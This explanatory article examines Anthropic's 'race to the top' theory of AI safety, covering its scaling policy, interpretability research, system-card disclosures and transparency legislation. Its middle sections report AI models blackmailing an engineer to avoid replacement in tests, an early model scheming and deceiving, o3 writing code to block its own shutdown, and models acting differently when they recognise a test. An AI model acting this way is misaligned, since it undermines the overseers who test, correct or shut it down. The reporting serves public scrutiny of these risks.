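# Anthropic's leaders on why transparency should produce a race to the top in AI safety

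## How one company's openness is supposed to move its rivals: the theory from 2021 to 2024

Anthropic is a San Francisco AI company that develops the Claude language models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and six senior colleagues left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. Jack Clark, another co-founder, led its policy team. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time, and its leaders have long warned that such models could cause catastrophes. They build them anyway partly because of a theory about competitors. Amodei expects that if a leading company publicly shows how it handles risk, and benefits from doing so, other companies will copy or outdo it. He calls this a race to the top.

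In a race to the bottom, commercial pressure leads companies to cut safety work in order to move faster. Amodei compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both kept silent. He faced this problem himself in the summer of 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, reports that Anthropic had just finished training the first Claude, and Amodei held it back for more safety testing. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race he had wanted to avoid began without Anthropic. Amodei told Perrigo he still suspected that he had made the right choice, "but it's not totally clear-cut". Hardly anyone outside the company knew about the delay at the time, so customers could not reward it. People in the AI safety community later gave Anthropic credit for the decision, which they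 took as a sign that the company meant what it said.

### From research papers to a policy that rivals could copy

*Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), the essay in which Anthropic first explained its strategy at length, never uses the phrase "race to the top". It mostly argues that safety researchers need to study frontier models and train them in-house, because some dangers may arise only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic said it published safety research under the motto "show, don't tell", but generally kept back work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up the field. It also promised "externally legible commitments" to go past certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models.

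In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak asked whether other labs would pay any attention to published safety work, and why. He expected everyone involved to face enormous incentives to accelerate, but found no discussion of incentives in the essay. Anthropic did address them in a single sentence, which suggested that other developers might invest more in safety if they saw that alignment research also made models more valuable.

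Six months later, Anthropic published a more definite document, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023 and is aimed at catastrophic risks. The policy defines these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program is level 1. Level 2, where Anthropic placed Claude at the time, covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that give a user little beyond what a search engine would. A level 3 model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomy. Anthropic left level 4 to be defined later.

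The levels are if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a given dangerous capability, the company will neither deploy it nor train a more powerful one until certain safeguards are in place. When Anthropic announced the policy, it hoped that adoption across frontier labs would create a race to the top, with "competitive incentives" directed straight at safety problems. The incentive is internal, because a company under such a rule has to solve the safety problem before it can build its next model, whether or not others admire it for doing so.

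Amodei presented the idea to governments that November, at the British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes scaling policies as a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute for it. Amodei wanted companies and countries to build on each other's versions. He also listed the practices that the RSP already required for level 2 models, including model cards. A developer publishes a model card with a model to report how it tested the model, what it found and what safeguards it added. A fuller form, the system card, later became usual. Outsiders can read the policy to learn what a company has promised, and the card to check some of what it did.

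### Three ways for good practice to spread

By 2024 Amodei was describing the race to the top as a general account of how companies influence each other. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November of that year, he connected it with his departure from OpenAI. He said that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and run "a clean experiment". If the new company attracts good people and holds its place in the market, he argued, others will copy it, and it will no longer matter which of them wins. Clark made the commercial case to Perrigo, saying "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money."

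Amodei (2026) gave the fullest statement two years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he looked back on the company's founding idea before turning to legislation. He wrote that a race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to bring them about elsewhere. He explicitly distinguished this from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He described three channels for doing so.

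The first channel is technical. A company publishes a safety method and its competitors adopt it, perhaps simply because it is useful, whether or not it affects their reputations. Amodei's usual example is interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic worked on it for three or four years without any commercial application and published the results. Published safety research can also have uses that Anthropic would rather not encourage. In 2023, a reader replied to Anthropic's post of "Core Views" on the forum LessWrong by pointing to Hyena, a new model architecture from a Stanford lab. Its designers had credited interpretability research as an inspiration, so work meant for safety had helped somebody build a more efficient system. An Anthropic researcher answered that the company doesn't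 assume any field of research is safe to publish and weighs each release separately.

The second channel is people who choose between companies, above all job candidates. Amodei has told a story about this at least twice. In the 2026 version, Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. When one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same with customers and the media. In the 2024 version, the practice was interpretability, and other companies soon had "interpretability teams" too. He thought some rivals were inspired, while others worried about looking irresponsible by comparison.

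He acknowledged in that interview that once others have copied a practice, it no longer sets Anthropic apart, and the company has to find a new one.

Amodei describes the mechanism specifically, but his evidence for it is vague. He names no company that changed course after hearing from a candidate, and a competitor could have had its own reasons to study the inside of its models. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says people underestimate it because it is decentralised and mostly implicit. Those qualities would also make it hard for an outsider to confirm. His testimony deserves some weight because he was present for many of these conversations, but he also has an interest in the conclusion.

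The third channel is public analysis of risk. If a developer explains in detail what could go wrong, society can oversee the whole industry better. Clark was working on this before the theory's name appeared in print. In his 2023 reply under Anthropic's forum post, he wrote that whenever he demonstrated the company's system to policymakers, he also made it fail in front of them. He recalled getting Claude to play along with a question about making rabies airborne, to show members of a congressional AI caucus how loose the safeguards on current models were. He said his team aimed to give officials impartial advice, including facts that did not favour Anthropic. He also conceded that the team had been open about individual talks and submissions but had not yet published an overview of its work.

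### When does disclosure change a rival's choice?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second channel depends on visibility. Two labs compete, and thorough testing lowers a lab's payoff by 3 units. If one lab's practice is visibly safer than its rival's, customers and recruits switch to it, which moves 5 units from the rival's payoff to its own.

If nobody outside can see the testing, a lab that tests pays 3 and wins nothing. Both labs skip it. If everybody can see it, one lab's results look like this:

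| | Rival skips testing | Rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab skips testing** | 0 | −5 |
| **Lab tests** | +2 | −3 |

The lab is better off testing whatever the rival does, because it gets 2 instead of 0 in one case and loses 3 instead of 5 in the other. The rival faces the same choice, so both test.

When both labs test, neither attracts anyone from the other, so each ends up 3 units worse off than if neither had tested. The labs therefore share an interest in making their practices hard to compare. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted an ecosystem with "no prisoner's dilemma". In this example the labs are still in one, but now neither can risk letting the other be the only one to test, and the public benefits.

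Partial visibility may achieve nothing. If outsiders notice the testing only half the time, the expected gain is 2.5 units, less than the cost of 3, so both labs skip the testing again. The gain exceeds the cost only if outsiders notice more than 60 per cent of the time.

"Noticing" here means that people can understand what the company publishes and that they believe it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people whose choices matter can understand a system card, and 70 per cent of those believe it. Only 56 per cent then do both, so the expected gain from testing is 2.8 units. That is less than the 3 units testing takes, so the lab doesn't test. Belief is the harder condition to meet, because a lab that can gain 5 units just by claiming to test will skip the testing and save the 3. Amodei's answer in 2024 was that researchers "look at substance". This is plausible for job candidates with technical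 training, but less so for business customers or journalists.

Finally, a lab has to gain more from a safety measure than it loses. If adopting the measure loses a lab 6 units and visible safety still wins it only 5, neither lab will adopt it, even with perfect transparency. Companies would therefore probably copy practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a policy, more readily than those that require a lot, such as holding back a finished model. Anthropic's pledge to pause required a large sacrifice, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped it in February 2026.

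### What the other companies did

Other AI companies published safety frameworks after the RSP, possibly in imitation of it. OpenAI (2023) issued a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, three months after the RSP, describing how it would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from its models. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the same month, a group of companies at the AI summit in Seoul committed to publishing their own safety frameworks. In a statement on the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic said that over 16 frontier companies had committed to follow safety and security plans, and called its own policy the first of the kind.

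At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in early 2025, Amodei said that within a few months of the RSP "the other companies all followed suit". That overstates how quickly and how widely they followed. DeepMind took eight months, and Amodei himself had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 that some companies still had no such mechanism.

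If a rival adopted a similar policy after Anthropic did, that is also weak evidence that Anthropic influenced it. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, with originating the responsible scaling framework that inspired Anthropic's policy, and a rival could have drawn on ARC Evals' work too.

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government also asked AI companies about nine areas of safety policy. The list in Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) begins with "Responsible Capability Scaling", and the company had sent its answers by 5 October. On 26 October, OpenAI (2023) produced an update for the same summit that already described a Preparedness Framework in development and reported on voluntary commitments the company had made in July. So OpenAI had a government request for this kind of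 document and a deadline for producing something. Ahead of the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) presented the framework as part of its progress on the commitments from Bletchley and Seoul.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces Preparedness Framework to track and mitigate AI risks* linked the framework to a different pressure, the criticism of OpenAI after it fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. That criticism may have affected how OpenAI presented the document in December, but it cannot explain the document's origin, because OpenAI was already working on it in October and did not fire Altman until November.

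Anthropic may still have played a part, since the British officials may have been following its example. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023), then Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that senior British officials were calling on other developers to propose mechanisms like the RSP. He cited a news report of 25 September, six days after the policy came out. Anthropic may therefore have influenced the British government, which in turn influenced OpenAI. This would be real influence, but closer to the third channel than to the recruiting story. The record of 2023 and 2024 contains very little evidence for or against the recruiting story.

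Moreover, only the practice of having a policy spread. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, warned in Perrigo's profile that such a voluntary process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and wanted governments to take over setting thresholds. Amodei did not really disagree. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that, for some of these dangers, it makes no difference that three companies out of five are safe if the other two are not, and that he did not think anyone could trust companies to keep to voluntary plans on their own.

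### The cost of being in front

Rivals will copy a company only if its models are at or near the frontier, but building such models gives those rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic had recognised this danger in "Core Views", which described a "difficult trade-off" between speeding up dangerous technology and doing safety research on systems too far behind to be informative.

Many of the readers who replied to Anthropic's forum post in 2023 were sympathetic, but their main worry was that the company was speeding up AI development. One wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "nontrivially accelerating AI hype and progress" through their rivalry. The same reader had heard from an employee that Anthropic meant to stay near the front of the field without leading it, and wondered how releasing Claude fitted with that. Another credited the company with not launching Claude before ChatGPT, when doing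 so could have brought it investment and attention. A third doubted that the delay had achieved much. This reader believed that OpenAI staff had heard about Claude and that this might have prompted ChatGPT, but gave that explanation odds of only about 30 per cent.

In a longer reply, a commenter attacked the case for frontier research itself. Anthropic had justified scaling partly by the surprises that larger models bring. The commenter argued that expecting surprises was a reason to stop and work out how the abilities of existing models had emerged.

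Anthropic did not stay just behind the leaders, if that was ever its policy. Perrigo noted that Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. Under the theory, Anthropic has a reason to lead, because a company that wants to set an example for its industry gains from being first, whereas a research programme needs models close to the frontier.

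Amodei conceded in November 2026 that there is "a real tension here". The race to the top works better for the leading company, he wrote, because it can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He argues that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, despite many mistakes in handling this tension, and points to occasions when the company gave up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they do not show how much faster OpenAI or Google moved because of Anthropic, which was the readers' complaint in 2023. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the company. In a footnote Amodei adds that the race to the top still works from behind, "just not quite as powerfully". If so, a company could accept somewhat less influence over its rivals in exchange for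 putting less pressure on them to speed up. He does not estimate how much influence Anthropic would lose in second place.

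## Why publish research and unflattering test results: the case made in 2025

A company can only set an example with practices that others can see. In 2025 Anthropic's leaders argued for publishing both research on how models work and the results of tests in which the company's own models behaved badly. Amodei's April essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, makes the case for the research.

He starts from a difference between language models and ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but nobody writes the steps a language model follows to summarise a document. Developers set the conditions for training, and training produces billions of numbers that together generate the summary. Researchers can read all of these numbers and still not know why the model produced one word rather than another.

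As a result, developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or seek power, because a deceptive model would also give reassuring answers. Amodei compared this to finding out whether somebody is a terrorist by asking them. Developers also cannot easily prove that such a tendency exists. Amodei thought nobody yet had solid evidence of one outside somewhat artificial experiments, and he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and those who found them laughable. Some readers objected that recent models already lied to users in everyday use. Amodei had already described roughly this kind of behaviour in a footnote, as closer to cheating on a test than to anything dangerous.

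His remedy was a diagnostic scan, an "MRI for AI", that would test for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that let users trick a model past its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training and scan it again. He warned them against training a model directly on the scan's results, because the scan would then no longer be an independent check.

### How close the scan is

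Anthropic's researchers first studied individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, and found that most of them responded to many unrelated concepts. They then used a technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that each matched a single concept. They call these combinations features, and found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3 per cent. Features also affect what a model does. When the researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

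Anthropic's researchers later traced circuits, which are groups of features that act in sequence. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers the "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". The researchers had found only a few circuits, working by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

In the exercise that came closest to the intended use, one team deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a habit of exploiting a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because the teams knew there was a problem to find and might have found it without those tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had meanwhile lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders because simpler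 methods did better on a practical task.

Amodei strongly expected a reliable scan to exist within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On that timeline the scan would come too late, so Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

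That deadline is now weeks away, or a year away if it includes all of 2027. Anthropic does use interpretability to investigate misbehaviour. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Joshua Batson's team had looked inside Claude during a test in which it resorted to blackmail, and had found patterns of activity that they identified as panic. But an ordinary test had already revealed the blackmail, and the team was explaining it. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) was still looking for misaligned behaviour by running models from six developers through simulated situations. This is weak evidence of how well it can scan Claude, because it cannot examine the internals of most rivals' models. Still, neither case comes near reliable detection of most problems, so on this evidence the goal remains unmet.

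### Competing in private and in public

The essay appeals to competition in two ways. Amodei warns rivals that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers need an explanation for each decision. Mortgage lenders, for example, must by law be able to explain their decisions. He writes that competitors who dislike this prospect should invest in interpretability too. This pressure would work even if nobody published anything. It could also discourage publication, because a company that explains its methods helps its rivals catch up.

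Amodei's other appeal depends on openness. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety policies and how they carry them out, including how they use interpretability before a release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which ones behaved more responsibly. He calls this second arrangement a race to the top. He did not want the law to require the scans themselves, because the methods were too new for lawmakers to know what to ask for. A company could serve both aims by publishing its methods and competing on the products it builds with them, but he does not say what Anthropic would publish and what it would keep private.

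In another footnote, he doubted that even companies within democracies could slow down to address a risk, because so much money is at stake. He hoped that truly compelling evidence of danger might make slowing down "just barely possible", and he expected such evidence to come from interpretability.

### The blackmail test

A month after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, described it as nearly three times the length of the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The card contained the most widely reported bad news the company had yet published about itself.

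Anthropic had told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

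The testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84 per cent figure therefore describes how Claude behaved when it had only those two choices, and is almost no help in estimating how often it would threaten a real user. Anthropic found no sign of coherent hidden goals and concluded that the behaviour did not amount to a major new risk.

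The card also included a warning from Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to test an early version of the model. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived at such high rates that it advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the early model's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it later reduced, but admitted that it had no results from the same tests on the finished model. Anthropic disclosed an alarming finding that it could have kept private, but readers had to rely on the company's own, similar tests for the claim that the problem was under control.

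The results drew a different response from the one a race to the top requires. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. She worried that other developers would conclude it was safer to say less. Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, an Anthropic product lead, had told her the company shared its safety standards to put "pressure on all the labs".

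Anthropic then ran a version of the test on other companies' models. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. For a few weeks the public had associated blackmail with the one developer that had reported it, although its rivals' models did much the same. People who assume a model is safe because its developer has reported no problems will punish the companies that do report them. According to CBS News, Anthropic later changed Claude, which no longer attempted blackmail when the company repeated the test.

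Amodei used the result in a New York Times article on 5 June 2025 to argue against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In the opening, which is reprinted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don’t Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*, he asks readers to imagine that a bot threatens to expose their affair, then explains that Claude had done this only in a test. Edwards (2025) recounts in *In 10 years, all bets are off* that Amodei compared the test to an aircraft maker's wind tunnel. Amodei also wrote that OpenAI's o3 had written code to prevent its own shutdown in an outside lab's test, and that Google had reported that Gemini was approaching the ability to help with cyberattacks.

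He argued from these cases that the federal government should require developers of the most capable models to publish how they test for risks and what they do about them. The leading companies already did much of this voluntarily, but he thought their incentives might change as models grew more powerful, and he did not want the public to have to hope they would continue. Two months earlier he had presented disclosure rules mainly as a way to encourage good practice. Now he also presented them as protection in case companies abandoned it.

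### Tobacco, crash tests and "Force us"

One of the reasons Anthropic's leaders have given for volunteering unflattering findings is moral, and it applies whether or not openness benefits the company. On the CBS programme 60 Minutes in November 2025, Amodei compared withholding them to the conduct of tobacco and opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous and did not talk about it.

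His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made a commercial argument a few weeks later. In WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025), an interview with Steven Levy, she said that colleagues sometimes ask whether the company really wants to publish a result, and that the answer is yes. She compared Anthropic's tests to a carmaker's crash tests. Footage of a dummy flying out of a car looks terrible, but engineers learn from it where to put seatbelts and airbags. Levy objected that the car didn't throw the dummy, whereas Claude had made the threats itself.

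Another weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic designed the blackmail test itself and chose to publish it. In the United States, a government agency and a body funded by insurers crash many makers' cars in the same way and publish the ratings, so buyers can compare them. Crash tests are therefore a better argument for common, independent tests than for each company's own disclosures.

Daniela Amodei thought the market was already partly pushing AI companies toward safety. She said no customer had ever asked her for a less safe product, and WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying that Anthropic's products set something like "minimum safety standards" for the economy. Her examples were models that make up fewer facts and produce less harmful content. Business customers notice those qualities every day, but they have much less reason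 to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

Clark (2025) looked to the public instead in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he gave in Berkeley and published that October. He compared humanity to a child who turns on the light hoping to see a pile of clothes and finds real creatures. He pointed to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning the model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew what it was. Such awareness also makes published tests harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

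Clark told his audience that people in AI should spend less time persuading others of their own fears and more time listening, including to labour groups and religious leaders. He said the public should then demand information about whatever worries them. If they are anxious about jobs, he said, "Force us to share economic data." He wanted similar pressure for data on mental health and child safety, and for details about misaligned systems. He expected a crisis and wanted transparency rules in place before it came. Because the public would press every company, including his own, his version of the argument does not need rivals to admire or imitate Anthropic.

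### What rivals disclosed in 2025

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations early in 2025 that other companies often followed Anthropic's lead, though "Not always", and that Anthropic sometimes followed theirs. Over the following months, several of these companies disclosed less than they had led people to expect. Goldman writes that Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that one governance expert called the card "meager". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI also released Grok 4 without one in July, and published a card only in August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the omission.

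The first two cases came before the backlash against Claude Opus 4, so the backlash cannot explain them. Google and OpenAI were already publishing late or not at all while Anthropic was, in its leaders' view, setting them an example. The Grok 4 case fits the theory better because a model card followed public criticism, though it came more than a month after people began using the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with those conditions, a careless company's release can lead a more careful company to lower its standards, as happens in a race to the bottom.

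Other evidence from the same year supports the argument made by Anthropic's leaders. In May, OpenAI launched a public web page for its safety test results. In August, the two companies published the results of tests each had run on the other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models in these simulated tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. Such an exchange gives each company a reason to look for problems the other has missed. But both companies had to agree to take part, and a company with more to hide could decline.

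A broader measure suggests the opposite. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked each company for a report on its own practices but had to gather the information themselves for six, including Anthropic.

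The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Anthropic scored 46, down five points from the year before. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta 29, while IBM came first with 95. Part of the fall must come from the researchers changing the indicators and adding companies they had never scored before. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to. Many indicators, such as water use, have little to do with catastrophic risk, so a developer can publish a very long system card and still score poorly.

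The largest companies' scores matter more here than the average. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid an especially low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. If so, the fear of looking irresponsible, which Amodei had noticed in his rivals, does push companies to disclose more, but only until they look no worse than their peers. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did, and more, and OpenAI was evidently not trying very hard to catch up.

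The index partly supports Daniela Amodei's argument, because the top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. But Anthropic, which gets about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses according to CBS News, scored only a little above average.

### Are alarming results a form of advertising?

Some critics think Anthropic publishes frightening findings because they make its products look powerful. CBS News reported that people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating risks to help the company's reputation and business. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who replied that people were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Others called Anthropic's approach "safety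 theater".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a more specific complaint. According to the institute, she thinks Anthropic has always concentrated on possible catastrophes at the expense of harms that current chatbots cause, such as ordinary errors, and has used a "veneer of safety" as marketing. Her point about emphasis is hard to dismiss, because a report that a model can scheme also makes it look clever, whereas a report that it gets simple things wrong does not. A company could publish only true results and still mislead people by choosing which ones to publish.

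Dario Amodei denies that Anthropic engages in safety theatre. He told 60 Minutes that people can already verify some of the company's claims, that others depend on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can." Daniela Amodei rejected the word "fear-mongering" and said that the company tries to describe benefits and dangers together. According to Rogelberg, Dario Amodei admitted on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made the pressure harder to bear.

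The leaders' theory works only if openness benefits the companies that practice it, so Anthropic's own gain from openness does not refute it. The blackmail result is also an odd choice for an advertisement, since it put some users off and Claude did worst in Anthropic's own comparison. But because Anthropic benefits, outsiders have good reason to want confirmation from someone who does not.

The suspicion has lasted. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's latest proposals would bring new accusations of a "marketing ploy". In August, Fortune (2026) reported his view that the public's dislike of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that developed over decades and that no advertising campaign will undo. If he is right, people who expect companies to trick them may see even an honest report of a failure as another trick.

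Independent testers could settle some of these doubts, but only if they can examine a model in time. In September 2026, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* repeated a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson responded that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other developers.

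## Turning voluntary disclosure into law: the July 2025 proposal and the state laws

Amodei formed his views on AI legislation during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener that went well beyond disclosure. It would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to create a governance programme before training such a model, then assess its risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state division would have overseen the process.

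Anthropic (2024) declined to support this version in a letter to a legislative committee on 23 July. It objected mainly that the state could sue a company for large penalties before any harm had occurred, if the company's safety plan fell short of standards that officials had yet to write. Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough to write them. Its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and the first product launch under it still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted each developer to design and publish its own plan, and the state mainly to enforce honesty about it. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer was liable.

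Legislators adopted many of these changes. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter signed by Amodei that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Amodei thought transparency would create public accountability and promote a race to the top. But with transparency alone, he wrote, "companies can declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval, so the law also needed stronger incentives, such as liability or insurance rules. He expected detailed mandates to make more sense once the field had settled on best practices, perhaps in two or three years. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

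Amodei gave his account of these events in December 2026, in a long X post answering a critic of Anthropic's record. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) contains the full post in Chinese translation. Amodei recalls concluding early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it, and that all of them detested it. For several weeks he spent hours a day drafting alternative structures for the bill and trying to soften the industry's opposition. He believes he nearly succeeded. He also thinks safety advocates pushed too strong a bill and made it a partisan cause online, which unintentionally helped build the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026.

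The letters confirm that Anthropic proposed a different structure and ended up cautiously favourable to the bill. But in 2024 the company also objected that prescriptive rules would probably be wrong, not just that the bill could not pass. The 2026 account puts much more weight on politics. Most of the negotiations were private, so outsiders can check little of that account.

### The July 2025 proposal, item by item

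At the start of July 2025, the US Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei had opposed the ban in the New York Times. Six days after the vote, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a framework that a state, the federal government or an international body could adopt. Axios described transparency rules as a light-touch approach, which suited an administration with no interest in strict rules.

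The proposal would apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models. Each would have to write a Secure Development Framework, a plan for assessing and reducing unreasonable risks from its models. The plan would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harm from a model that acts on its own in ways its developer did not intend. The developer would publish the plan on its website, with sensitive details removed, and certify its own compliance, which nobody else would have to confirm.

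A developer would also publish a system card with each new model and update the card whenever it substantially revised the model.

The framework would make it illegal for a lab to lie about whether it was following its plan. Anthropic included this partly to protect whistleblowers. Existing laws generally protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law, but an employee who reports that a lab ignored a voluntary plan may have no violation to point to. If the lie were illegal, the existing protection would cover employees who reported it, without a new whistleblower statute.

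Finally, Anthropic wanted minimum standards that started out light and could change as experts came to agree on good practice. It warned that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so a law that fixed them would soon require the wrong tests.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for making these disclosures compulsory. The first, which Amodei had already given in the New York Times, was that companies could withdraw voluntary disclosures. The second, which a sceptic could accept without sharing Anthropic's fears, was that people disagreed about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and the published plans and system cards would give lawmakers evidence on whether to regulate further.

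The proposal includes the transparency that Amodei had called essential in his letter to Newsom, but not the liability or other hard incentive that he had also called essential.

### Which companies the rules reach

Anthropic suggested exempting smaller developers, with example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital equipment. A developer above either threshold would be covered, so a lab with $60 million in revenue would be exempt if it spent $300 million a year but covered if it spent $1.2 billion. The spending threshold matters because a well-funded lab can build a very powerful model before it earns much revenue.

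California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, uses different criteria to decide which companies it covers. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The statute has no spending test. The table assumes that every lab has trained a model above the computing threshold and would meet any capability test under Anthropic's proposal.

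| Annual revenue | Annual spending | July 2025 proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $300 million | Exempt | Basic duties |
| $60 million | $1.2 billion | Covered | Basic duties |
| $200 million | $300 million | Covered | Basic duties |
| $600 million | $1.2 billion | Covered | Full duties |

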